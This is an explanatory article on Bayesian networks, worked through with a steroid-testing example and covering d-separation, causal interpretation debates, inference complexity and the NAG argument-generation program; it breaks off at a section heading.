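# Bayesian networks in argumentation and decision support

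## What a Bayesian network is

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, together with a table of probabilities for each variable. A computer can use the diagram and tables to work out how evidence about some variables should change belief in the others, such as how much a positive test should raise the probability of a disease. Some writers call Bayesian networks belief networks.

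People who study arguments use Bayesian networks to work out how strongly evidence supports a conclusion. Decision makers use them to put a probability on what they care about, the network's target variable. In both cases the network is normative. It describes how people ought to reason from a set of assumptions, which can be very different from how they do reason. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) lists medicine, education, engineering, surveillance, law and the environment among the fields that have adopted the method.

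The practice of drawing influences as arrows with numbers attached goes back to path analysis, which the American geneticist Sewall Wright invented in 1918. In 1920 he applied it to the coat patterns of guinea pigs, using a diagram with drawings of the coats in place of variable names (*Sewall Wright, path analysis and d-separation*, 2016). *Wright's path analysis* (Dong, 2024) reports that he attributed about 42% of the variation in a randomly mating group to heredity and nearly all the rest to irregularities of development. Few statisticians took notice, and social scientists rediscovered the method only several decades later. Wright's diagrams had a single coefficient on each arrow and assumed that influences simply add up. Bayesian networks, which use probability tables instead, came out of artificial intelligence in the 1980s, when Judea Pearl, a computer scientist in Los Angeles, wanted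 a model of how people combine evidence from many sources. He set out the idea in *Bayesian Networks* (1985) and at greater length in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (1986). His 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* brought the theory together, and Nicholson and colleagues credit it with launching the field.

### Variables, arrows and tables

A variable is anything that can take one of several values, called its states. For example, "sample result" might have the states positive and negative. A variable's states must cover every possibility and must not overlap.

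Nicholson and colleagues teach the remaining ideas with a doping problem they wrote to train users of BARD, their software for building networks in groups. In the problem, Olympic officials test randomly chosen competitors for steroids. Past tests indicate that 4% of weightlifters take performance-enhancing drugs, that runners are half as likely to (2%), and that swimmers are half as likely as runners (1%). The test comes back positive for 2% of clean athletes (false positives) and negative for 5% of those who dope (false negatives). The laboratory takes two samples, A and B, and analyses B only if A is positive. Officials ban an athlete for two years if the probability of guilt reaches 98%.

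Sam is a swimmer, and both of her samples are positive. She blames M879, an approved medication that was recently found to sometimes cause positive results. Her doctor confirms that she took it for a very rare condition. Should the officials ban her?

The network for this problem has six variables: the athlete's event, whether she dopes, whether she takes M879, whether officials test her, and the results of samples A and B. An arrow runs from the event to doping, because the rate of doping differs between sports. Arrows also run from doping and from M879 to the sample A result, because either can make it positive. Each arrow runs from a parent variable to a child variable. No path that follows the arrows may return to its starting variable.

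Each variable then gets a probability table, with one row for every combination of its parents' states. Doping has one parent with three states, so its table has three rows, and each row adds up to 100%.

| Event | Doping | Not doping |
|---|---|---|
| Weightlifting | 4% | 96% |
| Running | 2% | 98% |
| Swimming | 1% | 99% |

A variable with no parents has only one row in its probability table. When an athlete's sport is unknown, the software computes a 2.33% probability of doping. That is the unweighted average of the three sports' doping rates, so the network evidently gives the three sports equal probability.

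Renooij (2001), in *Probability elicitation for belief networks*, points out that the number of probabilities for a variable rises exponentially with the number of its parents. With ten yes-or-no parents, the variable's probability table has 1,024 rows. A common way to avoid filling in every row is to assume that each parent can bring about the effect on its own, with its own probability and regardless of the others. The expert then supplies roughly one number per parent, and a formula fills in the remaining rows. Pearl calls this pattern a noisy OR gate. The assumption fails where causes interfere with each other.

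### The joint probability as a product

The joint probability of a set of variables is the probability of one complete combination of their states, for example that an athlete is a swimmer, dopes, does not take M879, and has two positive samples. If you know the joint probability of every combination, you can calculate any other probability involving the variables by adding and dividing. Pearl argued that nobody can write down the full list. With n yes-or-no variables it has 2ⁿ entries, which is more than a billion for thirty variables. People don't keep such numbers in memory either, though they will readily say how likely one complication is in a patient with a known disease.

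The arrows shorten the list. Take a cut-down version of the doping network in which officials test everybody and the laboratory always analyses both samples. Write E for the event, D for doping, M for M879, and A and B for the two results. A rule of probability that holds for any five variables whatever allows one to build up the joint probability one variable at a time. The vertical bar means "given":

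P(E, D, M, A, B) = P(E) × P(D | E) × P(M | E, D) × P(A | E, D, M) × P(B | E, D, M, A)

So far this saves nothing. But the diagram has no arrow into M, so the third factor shrinks to P(M). Once one knows whether the athlete dopes and whether she takes M879, her sport makes no difference to the sample results, and neither sample makes any difference to the other. That leaves:

P(E, D, M, A, B) = P(E) × P(D | E) × P(M) × P(A | D, M) × P(B | D, M)

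Every factor is now an entry in one of the tables. The general formula has the same shape, with one table entry for each variable:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × P(x₂ | parents of x₂) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The full list of combinations for the cut-down network requires 47 separate numbers, while the tables require 14. This gap becomes much larger as networks grow, provided that no variable has many parents.

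Pearl had a second reason for preferring this form. Suppose an expert describes three variables by giving a joint probability for each pair. Usually no probability model will fit all three answers. If the expert gives only two of the pairs, many models fit and some probabilities are left undetermined. Using a probability table for each variable given its parents avoids both problems. An expert can fill in each table without looking at the others, and the product of the tables is always a consistent model, even if they are badly wrong.

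### Bayes' theorem and Sam's two samples

Bayes' theorem is the rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence. Call the claim H and the evidence E (no longer the athlete's event). The probability of the claim after the evidence, its posterior, equals the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, times the probability of the claim beforehand, its prior, divided by the overall probability of the evidence:

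P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

For Sam, H is "she dopes", with a prior of 1%, and the evidence is a positive sample A. The overall probability of a positive has two parts, one from athletes who dope and one from athletes who do not:

P(doping | A positive) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) = 0.0095 / 0.0293 ≈ 32%

The same calculation is easier to believe when it uses counts of people. Of 10,000 swimmers, 100 dope, and 95 of those test positive. The other 9,900 are clean, but 2% of them, or 198, also test positive. So 95 of the 293 positives, about 32%, come from dopers. This share depends heavily on the false positive rate. In a similar example in Plus Magazine, 1% of athletes also dope, but the test is wrong 5% of the time for both dopers and clean athletes, and only about 16% of positives come from dopers.

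For sample B, the 32% takes over as the prior:

P(doping | A and B positive) = (0.95 × 0.324) / (0.95 × 0.324 + 0.02 × 0.676) ≈ 96%

The software calculates 32.41% and 95.79%, each about 0.01 percentage points below the hand calculation, which leaves out the small chance that a swimmer is taking M879.

Sam's 96% is below the 98% required for a ban, so she avoids one even before her doctor has said anything. With the same two positive tests, the probability would be 97.9% for a runner and 98.9% for a weightlifter. Only the weightlifter would be banned, purely because of how often other people in the same sport have cheated. This difference isn't an error in Bayes' theorem, but no network can settle whether a tribunal ought to use such a prior.

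### Conditional independence

Using the 32% as a fresh prior assumes that samples A and B are conditionally independent given whether Sam dopes. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, neither carries information about the other. The samples are not independent in the ordinary sense, since a positive A makes a positive B much more likely. The hand calculation assumes that, given whether Sam dopes, an error on one sample does not change the chance of an error on the other. If sample B always repeated the result of sample A, errors included, the second positive would add nothing, and the probability would stay at 32% instead of rising to 96%.

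Pearl states that a posterior may serve as the next prior only when the pieces of evidence are independent given the claim. He illustrates this with a murder trial in which one of three suspects is the killer. The killer was probably the last to hold the weapon, and the last holder left the fingerprints that a laboratory examines. Before the laboratory reports, the suspects' probabilities of being the last holder are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The examiner rates the match to each suspect's prints at 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50. Multiplying each probability by the matching rating gives 0.48, 0.18 and 0.05, and rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 0.676, 0.254 and 0.07. If a second, independent laboratory reports 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90, multiplying and rescaling again gives 0.516, 0.322 and 0.161. The first suspect is still the most likely last holder, although the second laboratory rated the third suspect's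 match highest.

The diagram makes such independencies visible without any numbers. There are three ways in which two arrows can meet at a variable:

- In a chain, such as event → doping → sample A, the middle variable passes information along until somebody learns its state. Once officials know for certain whether Sam dopes, her sport has no further bearing on the sample.
- In a fork, such as sample A ← doping → sample B, the two effects inform each other through their common cause, and knowing the cause cuts the connection.
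- In a collision, such as doping → sample A ← M879, the rule is reversed. The two causes are independent to begin with, and they become dependent when somebody learns the effect, or learns something that follows from the effect, such as a news report of a failed test.

Two variables are independent, given what is known, if every path between them is blocked in one of these ways. In the doping network, samples A and B share two parents, so they are independent only when both doping and M879 are known. The medication M879 is a shared source of error that would make the simple hand calculation wrong.

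### Explaining away

When the doctor confirms that Sam took M879, the software's probability of doping drops from 95.79% to 49.24%, even though the samples have not changed. This pattern, in which confirming one cause of an observed effect lowers the probability of another, is called explaining away.

Nicholson and colleagues don't state how often M879 triggers a positive, but one can work backwards from their answer. A probability of 49.24% means odds of about 0.97 to 1, and Sam's prior odds were 1 to 99, so the two samples together must have multiplied the odds by about 96. If both samples follow the same table, each multiplied the odds by about 9.8, the square root of 96. Among people who take M879, then, a positive is about 9.8 times as likely from a doper as from a clean athlete, compared with 47.5 times (95% against 2%) among everyone else. The round numbers 98% and 10% have the right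 ratio, and they complete the table as follows.

| Doping | Takes M879 | Positive sample |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 95% |
| No | No | 2% |
| Yes | Yes | 98% (derived) |
| No | Yes | 10% (derived) |

Other pairs in the same ratio would also give 49.24%, so the two derived values are only a plausible reconstruction. If one swimmer in 10,000 takes the medication, also a derived figure, the completed table reproduces all three of the software's results for Sam to two decimal places.

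The reconstruction helps show why the doctor's statement has such a large effect. Two positive samples raise the probability that Sam takes M879 only from 1 in 10,000 to about 2 in 10,000. Because the drug is so rare, the innocent explanation hardly affects the result until the doctor speaks. Explaining away also works in the other direction, so if Sam had confessed to doping, the probability of M879 would have fallen back to about 1 in 10,000.

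Confirming one cause can instead raise the probability of another, a case Wellman and Henrion (1993) also analysed in *Explaining 'explaining away'*. If two chemicals are harmless apart but catch fire when they mix, finding traces of one after a warehouse fire makes it more likely that the other was there. Which pattern applies depends on a property of the child's table that Wellman and Henrion call product synergy. For two yes-or-no causes that are independent beforehand, one multiplies the probability of the effect with both causes present by its probability with neither, and compares the result with the product of its probabilities under each cause alone. If the first product is smaller, the causes explain each other away, as in Sam's test, where the derived values give 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.02 and 0.95 × 0.10 ≈ 0.10.

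## What the arrows do and do not say about causes

The arrows in a Bayesian network determine which probability tables to multiply, and therefore which variables are independent of which. The calculation does not depend on whether the arrows also stand for causes. In the doping network, most readers will take the arrow from doping to the sample A result to mean that doping causes positive results. Statisticians and philosophers still dispute whether arrows may be read this way.

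### Reading independence off the diagram

If we ignore the medication M879, event → doping → sample A is a simple chain. A weightlifter's sample is positive with probability 0.95 × 0.04 + 0.02 × 0.96 ≈ 5.7%, and a swimmer's with probability 2.9%. Athletes who dope test positive with probability 95% in every sport.

The fork, sample A ← doping → sample B, works the same way. A swimmer's positive sample A raises the chance that her sample B is positive from 2.9% to about 32%. If officials already know that she dopes, the chance is 95% whatever sample A showed.

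Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, give an example of a collision, where two arrows meet. Rain and traffic can each delay a journey. They are independent, with probabilities of 80% and 40%. Traffic alone causes a delay in 90% of cases and rain alone in 60%, and nothing else causes delays. With both present, the journey is on time only if rain does not delay it (40%) and traffic does not either (10%), so the chance of a delay is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 96%.

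| Rain | Traffic | Probability of this combination | Chance of a delay | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 32% | 96% | 30.72% |
| Yes | No | 48% | 60% | 28.80% |
| No | Yes | 8% | 90% | 7.20% |
| No | No | 12% | 0% | 0% |

The last column adds up to 66.72%, the overall probability of a delay. The two rows with rain contribute 59.52 points of it, so observing a delay raises the probability of rain from 80% to 59.52 / 66.72 ≈ 89%. If the traveller then learns that there was traffic, only the rows with traffic remain, and the probability of rain falls to 30.72 / 37.92 ≈ 81%, almost back to where it started. This is another case of explaining away, because traffic would very probably have caused the delay by itself. If the traveller learns instead that the roads were clear, rain becomes certain.

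The general rule about blocked paths is called d-separation, with the d standing for directional. *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of Pearl's book *Causality* (2009), defines a path as any unbroken route through the diagram, along the arrows or against them. A set of known variables blocks a path if either of these holds:

- the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in the set;
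- the path contains a collision, and neither its middle variable nor anything downstream of that variable is in the set.

If the set blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given the set, whatever numbers the tables contain.

Pearl's example has five variables. The season affects both whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, either of these can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. Two paths connect rain with the sprinkler. Knowing the season blocks the path through the season. The arrows on the other path collide at the wet pavement, so that path stays blocked as long as nobody has evidence about whether the pavement is wet. Rain and the sprinkler are therefore independent given the season. If somebody then slips, the second path is no longer blocked, and ruling out rain makes the sprinkler more likely.

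There is a second test that always gives the same answer, and some people find it easier. The Cambridge statistician Philip Dawid sets it out in *What Is a Causal Graph?* (2024):

1. Delete every variable that the question does not mention, unless it lies upstream of one that it does.
2. Draw a line between any two parents that share a child and have no link, then remove all the arrowheads.
3. Look for a route between the two variables that avoids the known ones. If there is none, they are independent.

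Suppose we ask whether rain and the sprinkler are independent given the season. The first step deletes the pavement variables, which leaves only the route through the season, so the two are independent. If slipperiness is also given, the wet pavement stays in, and the procedure draws a line between rain and the sprinkler because both are parents of wet pavement, so they are no longer independent.

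The rule finds every independence that the arrows alone guarantee. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Deciding Markov Equivalence of Directed Cyclic Graphical Models* (2013) credits the philosopher Peter Spirtes with proving this, including for diagrams with loops.

### Networks that no observation can tell apart

Different diagrams can imply exactly the same independences. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, compare the chain a → b → c, the reversed chain a ← b ← c, the fork a ← b → c and the collision a → b ← c. Bayes' theorem allows anyone to turn the first arrow of the chain around, because

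P(a) × P(b | a) = P(a, b) = P(b) × P(a | b)

For any tables in the chain, one can therefore calculate tables for the fork and the reversed chain that give every combination the same probability. In the doping example, the fork would start from the overall 2.33% rate of doping and would need the distribution of sports among those who dope (57% weightlifters, 29% runners and 14% swimmers). The chain and the fork give the same posteriors after any observation, and no number of further test results would favour one over the other.

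In a collision, by contrast, a and c are independent as long as b is unknown. This is false in the doping example, because weightlifters test positive about twice as often as swimmers.

Verma and Pearl prove that two diagrams are equivalent if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same unshielded collisions, where two parents with no link between them share a child. The links must match because two variables have a link exactly when no set of other variables makes them independent. Unshielded collisions must match because they are the only kind of junction where learning the middle variable creates a dependence between its neighbours.

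In the cut-down doping network with M879 put back in, the condition fixes the direction of four of the five arrows. Doping and M879 have no arrow between them, and both have arrows into sample A and sample B, so none of those four arrows can be reversed. The arrow between event and doping can point either way.

Data can prove even those four arrows to be causal only under two further assumptions. The first is that no unobserved variable is at work. Verma and Pearl imagine a data set that fits only diagrams with an arrow from a to b, although b happened before a. They explain this by supposing an unknown common cause of both. The second is that the data contain no accidental independences. For example, a training camp might push athletes towards doping through pressure and away from it through supervision. If the two effects cancelled exactly, camp and doping would look unrelated. Verma and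 Pearl cite a proof by Spirtes and colleagues that such coincidences have measure zero, so tables drawn at random would almost never contain one.

That proof seems less reassuring in practice than it sounds, because in a finite sample a near cancellation looks the same as an exact one. People also often design systems so that effects cancel out. A good thermostat, for example, makes the indoor temperature look independent of the weather.

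### Seeing and doing

A causal network is a Bayesian network whose arrows are also used to predict the effects of interventions, in which somebody sets a variable from outside instead of observing it. Suppose a dispatcher holds the coach at the depot for an hour. The traveller is now certain of a delay, but the probability of rain stays at 80%, because the dispatcher's decision gives no information about the weather. If the traveller had observed the delay without knowing its cause, the probability of rain would have risen to 89%.

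The formula for an intervention takes the product of tables and strikes out the table of the variable that somebody has set. Writing do(X = s) for "somebody sets X to s",

P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(X = s)) = the product of P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ) over every variable except X

for combinations in which X has the value s, and zero for all others. Nothing else changes. *Robust Weighted Triangulation of Causal Effects Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) calls this a truncated factorization, or g-formula, and traces it to the epidemiologist James Robins in 1986 and to Pearl. For the held coach it leaves P(rain) × P(traffic), which is why rain keeps its prior.

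Cruz and colleagues asked what happens if the traveller avoids traffic by leaving at another time. The probability falls from 67% to 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. Observing that the roads were clear would give the same 48%, because traffic has no parents in this network, so removing its table loses no information.

When the variable does have parents, observing it and setting it can lead to different probabilities for other variables. Pearl's sprinkler example shows this with some invented numbers. In the dry season, which lasts half the year, it rains on 10% of days and the sprinkler is on for 80% of days. In the wet season, it rains on 50% of days and the sprinkler is on for 20% of days. Someone who sees the sprinkler running should put the chance that it is the dry season at 80%, and so the chance of rain at 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 18%. Someone who turns the sprinkler on learns nothing about the season,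 and should put the chance of rain at 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 30%.

Interventions can also distinguish networks that observation cannot. A network with an arrow from event to doping and one with the arrow reversed give the same probabilities for athletes whom nobody has moved between events. But if we move a randomly chosen athlete into swimming, her probability of doping becomes 1% under the first network and stays at 2.33% under the second.

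Dawid shows this difference by adding a variable to the diagram that records how the value came about. The variable is "idle" when nobody interferes, and otherwise it records which value somebody imposed. With this indicator F attached, the two networks become F → event → doping and F → event ← doping. Only the second has an unshielded collision, so they are no longer equivalent. One experiment may not distinguish all the equivalent diagrams, however. In Dawid's three-variable example, an indicator on A separates A → B → C from A ← B ← C and A ← B → C, but does not separate those two from each other. *Causal Structure Learning* (2022) gives the general result for any collection of experiments, and the test is again whether the enlarged diagrams have the same unshielded collisions.

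### The dispute over the causal reading

Everything so far has been proved, and all sides of the dispute accept it. They disagree about what justifies treating the arrows as causes.

The philosophers Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines built a theory on two assumptions. The causal Markov condition holds that a variable is independent of its non-effects once its direct causes are known. Faithfulness holds that the data contain no accidental independences. Under both assumptions, an algorithm can infer causal structure from independences in data, though it cannot distinguish between causal graphs that imply the same independences. Much structure learning is based on this approach. In *Rabbit Hunting*, Glymour calls the result "a practical theory of causal inference and prediction".

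In *Causation and decision* (2022), Pearl argues that data alone can never supply the causal content, so at least part of it must come from the judgement of somebody who knows the subject. An expert decides on an arrow by asking which variables "listen to" which others, that is, what the direct sources of variation in a variable are. Pearl thinks people do this well because they store causal knowledge in roughly this form. He reports that after 37 years of working with written lists of conditional independences, he still can't tell by inspection whether a list has left something out, but he never doubts whether a diagram represents what he knows.

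The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright attacked the causal Markov condition. Her best-known counterexample is a chemical factory that produces a substance, say, 80% of the time it runs, and produces a pollutant when and only when it produces the substance. The factory is the only common cause, and neither product causes the other. The condition therefore requires the two to be independent given that the factory is running. If they were, they would appear together 64% of the time, but they appear together 80% of the time.

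The usual reply is that the description is too coarse. The reaction is an event between the factory and its products, and once the network includes it, the two products are independent again. Cartwright can answer that if the process is chancy at every level, there may be no such earlier event to find. I think the usual reply mostly succeeds for practical purposes, since a modeller can add a variable for the reaction, provided they notice the problem. *Should Causal Models always be Markovian?*, a paper on medical models, supports Cartwright's position for a different reason.

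It argues that forks with several causes are widespread in contemporary medicine, and it offers a model of them that drops the condition but remains mathematically tractable.

In *Beware of the DAG!*, Dawid (2010) criticises using a diagram to move from independences in purely observational data to causal conclusions, and asks for far more explicit justification than is usual. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is the diagram of a Bayesian network without its tables.) His 2024 article compares an arrow to a construction line in an architect's plan, which helps with the drawing but corresponds to nothing in the house. He also finds the informal definitions circular, because checking whether an arrow correctly marks a "direct cause" requires an account of direct causes that does not mention the diagram, and hardly anyone provides one. He instead defines a cause by what happens under intervention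 and puts the intervention indicators into the diagram.

Pearl disagreed, replying that one can't attach an indicator correctly without already knowing which way the arrows run, so the plain diagram must contain causal knowledge from the start. He added that there are some causes no one can manipulate, and that "the moon causes tides" should make sense without imagining someone moving the moon.

In his answer, *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2022), Dawid accepts much of this. He writes that he never meant to add indicators to an arbitrary diagram, and that he and Pearl essentially agree that the starting point must be a diagram with causal assumptions built in. He wants those assumptions stated explicitly so that others can check them, and he considers "listening" an obscure metaphor until Pearl explains it more fully.

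The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow and does not extend to the practical consequences. A tribunal that only wants to update on test results can use any of the equivalent networks, but a sports federation that wants to know whether closing a training camp would reduce doping needs the arrows to be causal. Passively collected test results alone cannot establish that, however many there are.

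### Why arguments run against the arrows

Arguments usually move from evidence to a claim, and the evidence is usually an effect of what the claim describes. Officials infer doping from a positive sample, for example, while the arrow runs from the doping to the sample. A Bayesian network allows this inference because learning about either variable can change the probability of the other, even if influence runs in only one direction.

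Drawing the arrow from claim to evidence makes the required probabilities easier to estimate. Pearl's chapter illustrates this with a gambler at the next table who calls out "twelve", which could have come from two dice or a roulette wheel. Hardly anyone could directly estimate the probability that the gambler was rolling dice, given the twelve. But the probability of a twelve is 1/36 with dice and 1/38 with the wheel, and counting the casino's tables for each game gives the prior.

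The probability of an effect given its cause also stays the same when the cause becomes more or less common. In Pearl's burglar alarm example, a burglary sets off the alarm with probability 95%, something else sets it off on 1% of nights, and burglars strike a given house on one night in 10,000. The odds form of Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the ratio is 0.95 / 0.01 = 95, and the probability of a burglary given an alarm is 0.94%. If burglaries became ten times as common, that probability would rise to about 8.7%, but the alarm's own probability table would not change. A network with its arrow from alarm to burglary would need new probabilities whenever the burglary rate changed.

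Reversing arrows can also make a network denser. Suppose somebody draws the journey example with arrows from delay to rain and from delay to traffic. Rain and traffic are dependent once the delay is known, so the network needs a third arrow between them. The tables must then include probabilities such as that of traffic given a delay and rain (about 52%), which few experts could estimate directly.

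Some arguments follow the arrows, as when a forecaster argues from rain to a likely delay. Others change direction. When Sam's doctor confirms that she took M879, the argument for her innocence follows the arrow from M879 to the positive samples, then goes against the arrow from doping to those samples. This argument works only because officials know the test results.

### What coherence guarantees

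Beliefs are coherent when they obey the rules of probability. Cruz and colleagues give two standard reasons for wanting coherence: it minimises prediction error, and it keeps people out of situations in which they lose whatever happens.

A traveller who is 80% sure it will rain and 30% sure it won't can be led into a certain loss. She would consider 80 pence a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 30 pence for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends £1.10 and gets back £1 whatever the weather. This can't happen if she takes all her probabilities from one Bayesian network, because the network's tables always multiply out to a single consistent probability distribution.

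The claim about prediction error depends on the network's inputs being true. One common measure of this error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Pearl's chapter notes that the conditional mean, here the posterior, has the smallest expected squared error. If the journey network's numbers are right, forecasting 89% after each delay gives an average squared error of about 0.096, compared with about 0.105 for staying at 80%.

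Suppose it really rains on 30% of days, but the forecaster has entered 80%. The correct posterior after a delay is 47%. The forecaster still says 89%, with an average squared error of about 0.43, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. Those forecasts are coherent, because coherence only rules out contradictions among a person's beliefs and does not require them to match the world.

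Missing variables cause similar problems. The journey network assumes that only rain and traffic cause delays. If the traveller is late on a dry day with clear roads, the network gives that observation a probability of zero, so Bayes' theorem would require dividing by zero and the posterior is undefined. If other causes delayed 20% of journeys without rain or traffic, a traveller who is late on clear roads should give rain a probability of about 93%, compared with 100% in the simpler network.

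### What exact updating costs

A computer could update a network by listing every combination of states, deleting those that conflict with the evidence and rescaling the probabilities of the rest, but the list soon becomes too long. Exact methods avoid writing out the list by doing the sums in a good order. The simplest is variable elimination.

Take an athlete of unknown sport with two positive samples. To get the probability of doping, the software has to add up over the three sports and over whether the athlete takes M879. The tables for the sport do not involve M879, and the tables for the samples do not involve the sport, so it can do each sum separately:

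P(D, both positive) = [sum over E of P(E) × P(D | E)] × [sum over M of P(M) × P(A positive | D, M) × P(B positive | D, M)]

The bracket for the sport gives 0.0233 for doping and 0.9767 for not doping. With the derived values for M879, the other bracket gives 0.9025 and 0.000401. Multiplying gives 0.02106 and 0.00039, and rescaling gives a 98.2% probability of doping. (This is just over the threshold for a ban, so officials who did not know Sam was a swimmer would have banned her.)

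The saving is small here but large in a long chain. To find the probability of the last variable in a chain of thirty yes-or-no variables, the software sums out the first variable, which leaves two numbers for the second, then sums out the second, and so on. This takes 29 steps of four multiplications each, instead of a sum over more than half a billion combinations.

No known method updates every network both exactly and quickly. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact updating is NP-hard, meaning that a fast general method would also give a fast method for a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to determine whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, such as "x or y or z" and "not x, or not y, or z". Each letter becomes a variable with no parents and a 50% chance of being true.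 Each condition becomes a child variable that is true exactly when the condition holds, and a final variable is true when all the conditions are. The probability that the final variable is true equals the share of assignments that satisfy the list, six out of eight in this example, so the puzzle has a solution exactly when that probability is above zero. A program that could always calculate this probability quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

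Cooper's result concerns the worst case, and many networks built in practice are far from it. The amount of computation depends on the size of the tables created during inference. Summing out a variable creates a new table covering all the variables that shared a table with it, and each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the new table's size. In a chain, the new tables never cover more than one or two variables. Treewidth is roughly the number of variables in the largest new table under the best possible order for summing out variables. For a fixed treewidth, the computation grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

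Having few parents per variable helps but isn't enough. In a 40 by 40 grid of variables with arrows running right and down, no variable has more than two parents, yet any order of elimination eventually produces a table over about 40 variables, with around a trillion entries. This happens because the grid's many loops tie together variables that a tree-shaped diagram would keep apart.

Where exact methods fail, software can simulate random cases from the tables and count how often the claim is true among those that match the evidence. This works poorly when the evidence is rare. With the derived values for M879, a million simulated swimmers would include only about two who both take the medication and have two positive samples, too few to judge Sam's case reliably.

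## NAG, a program that argues from two networks

A Bayesian network can calculate how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind, but a person who doubts the answer will usually want reasons in sentences. In the late 1990s Ingrid Zukerman, Richard McConachy and Kevin Korb, computer scientists at Monash University in Australia, wrote a program called the Nice Argument Generator, or NAG, that picks such reasons out of a network. They called an argument nice if it was sound and also persuaded the person reading it. An argument can have either property without the other, so NAG tests each one on a separate network.

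### Two networks and two targets

Zukerman, McConachy and Korb (1998) describe the design in *Bayesian Reasoning in an Abductive Mechanism for Argument Generation and Analysis*. The normative network contains the developers' best account of the subject. The user network contains what the reader presumably believes, and can differ from the normative one in its arrows as well as its probabilities. Whoever runs the program supplies a claim to argue for, a short preamble, and a target range of belief for each network, such as 50% to 60%. A range is more useful than "as high as possible" because some arguments are meant to weaken a belief that is too strong. The two ranges can differ. McConachy, Korb and Zukerman point out in *Deciding What Not to Say* that it may be enough to moderately convince the reader of something that the evidence supports very well.

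NAG's argument consists of propositions and links that the two networks share. Zukerman, McConachy and colleagues illustrate this with a murder story in *Exploratory Interaction with a Bayesian Argumentation System*. In the normative network, the evidence that a man called Poochie was outside the victim's window is that his ladder was there and nobody else could use it. The user is unsure whether anybody else could use it, and also believes that somebody saw Poochie at a toy shop that night. NAG's argument uses the ladder and leaves out the toy shop, which is not in the normative network. When NAG updates both networks with this argument, the normative network gives a strong belief that Poochie was outside the window, and the user's network gives a moderate one.

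NAG's developers assumed that people who disagree may also disagree about what is evidence for what. Simulations of debate often leave this out. In the basic version of the model in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023), a Bayesian network generates the simulated world, and every agent has an accurate copy of that network.

### The asteroid and the dinosaurs

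The 1998 paper follows one argument through the program. The claim is that a large, iridium-rich asteroid struck the Earth about 65 million years ago. The preamble says that the dinosaurs died out at about that time and that giant sequoias became much more common in California.

NAG first selects the parts of its networks that look relevant. Each Bayesian network has a semantic network on top of it, which links related concepts such as "dinosaur" and "reptile" and has no probabilities. The program activates every proposition that contains at least two concepts from the claim and the preamble. In this example, those propositions are the claim, the extinction, the sequoias, and the discovery of many iridium deposits 65 million years old. Activation spreads from them along the links of both kinds of network and fades over time, and NAG adds any proposition above a threshold to the draft. This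 adds a cooling of the Earth, a disease among the dinosaurs, iridium settling over a wide area, and an explosion that threw up material and released a lot of energy.

The draft now connects the explosion to the asteroid, but not yet the iridium deposits, the sequoias or the extinction.

Next, routines called reasoning agents search for further support in the program's sources, which can include rule bases and ordinary databases as well as networks. They return material blocking the Sun, material settling at the poles and elsewhere, a giant crater and a tidal wave. They also connect the iridium deposits to the explosion. The draft is then in two separate pieces, one running from the iridium through the explosion to the asteroid, and the other connecting the cooling with the sequoias and the extinction. If two sources contain a link between the same two propositions, NAG keeps the one from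 the source that can express more about probabilities. Often a source gives only a single conditional probability, so the program assumes that the new link works independently of the variable's other parents. The developers call this assumption dangerous, and the program logs each use of it so that a person can trace the fault in a bad argument.

The program then updates the part of each network that the draft covers and compares the claim's probability in each network with its target range. The user already believes only one of the possible premises connected to the claim, the one about the iridium deposits, so both probabilities are too low.

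In the second cycle, the newly connected propositions join the active set, and the cooling receives activation from the sequoias, the extinction and the blocked Sun. The agents find only two new items, a link from the blocked Sun to the cooling and the discovery of a giant crater in the Gulf of Mexico. The link joins the two pieces of the draft, so the extinction and the sequoias become evidence for the asteroid. Both probabilities are now within their ranges.

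Finally, NAG deletes premises, recalculating after each deletion to check that the argument still works. It removes the disease, the settling material and the tidal wave because they contribute little. It also removes the crater, because the argument reaches both targets without it. The remaining argument mostly runs against the arrows, from effects to causes. The extinction and the sequoias suggest a cooling, and the cooling suggests that something blocked the Sun. The blocked Sun and the iridium suggest an explosion, which suggests an asteroid.

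Many readers would consider the crater the best evidence. *Attention During Argument Generation and Presentation*, by Zukerman, McConachy and Korb, describes another version of the example in which the program keeps the crater and discards widespread deposits of shocked quartz, although it gives them a high probability. The program stops deleting when the argument is short and still sufficient, so it may delete the strongest evidence.

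NAG can also leave out steps that the reader will infer unaided. In an example from McConachy and colleagues, an imaginary country, Phobos, may be building nuclear weapons. Reconnaissance reports of reactors are a premise, and "Phobos is building nuclear reactors" is an intermediate conclusion. To decide whether to state it, NAG sets the conclusion's probability to 50% in a copy of the user network and updates it from its immediate premises alone. If the probability jumps, and the premises are still active in the simulated reader's attention, NAG omits the conclusion.

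### When the two measures disagree

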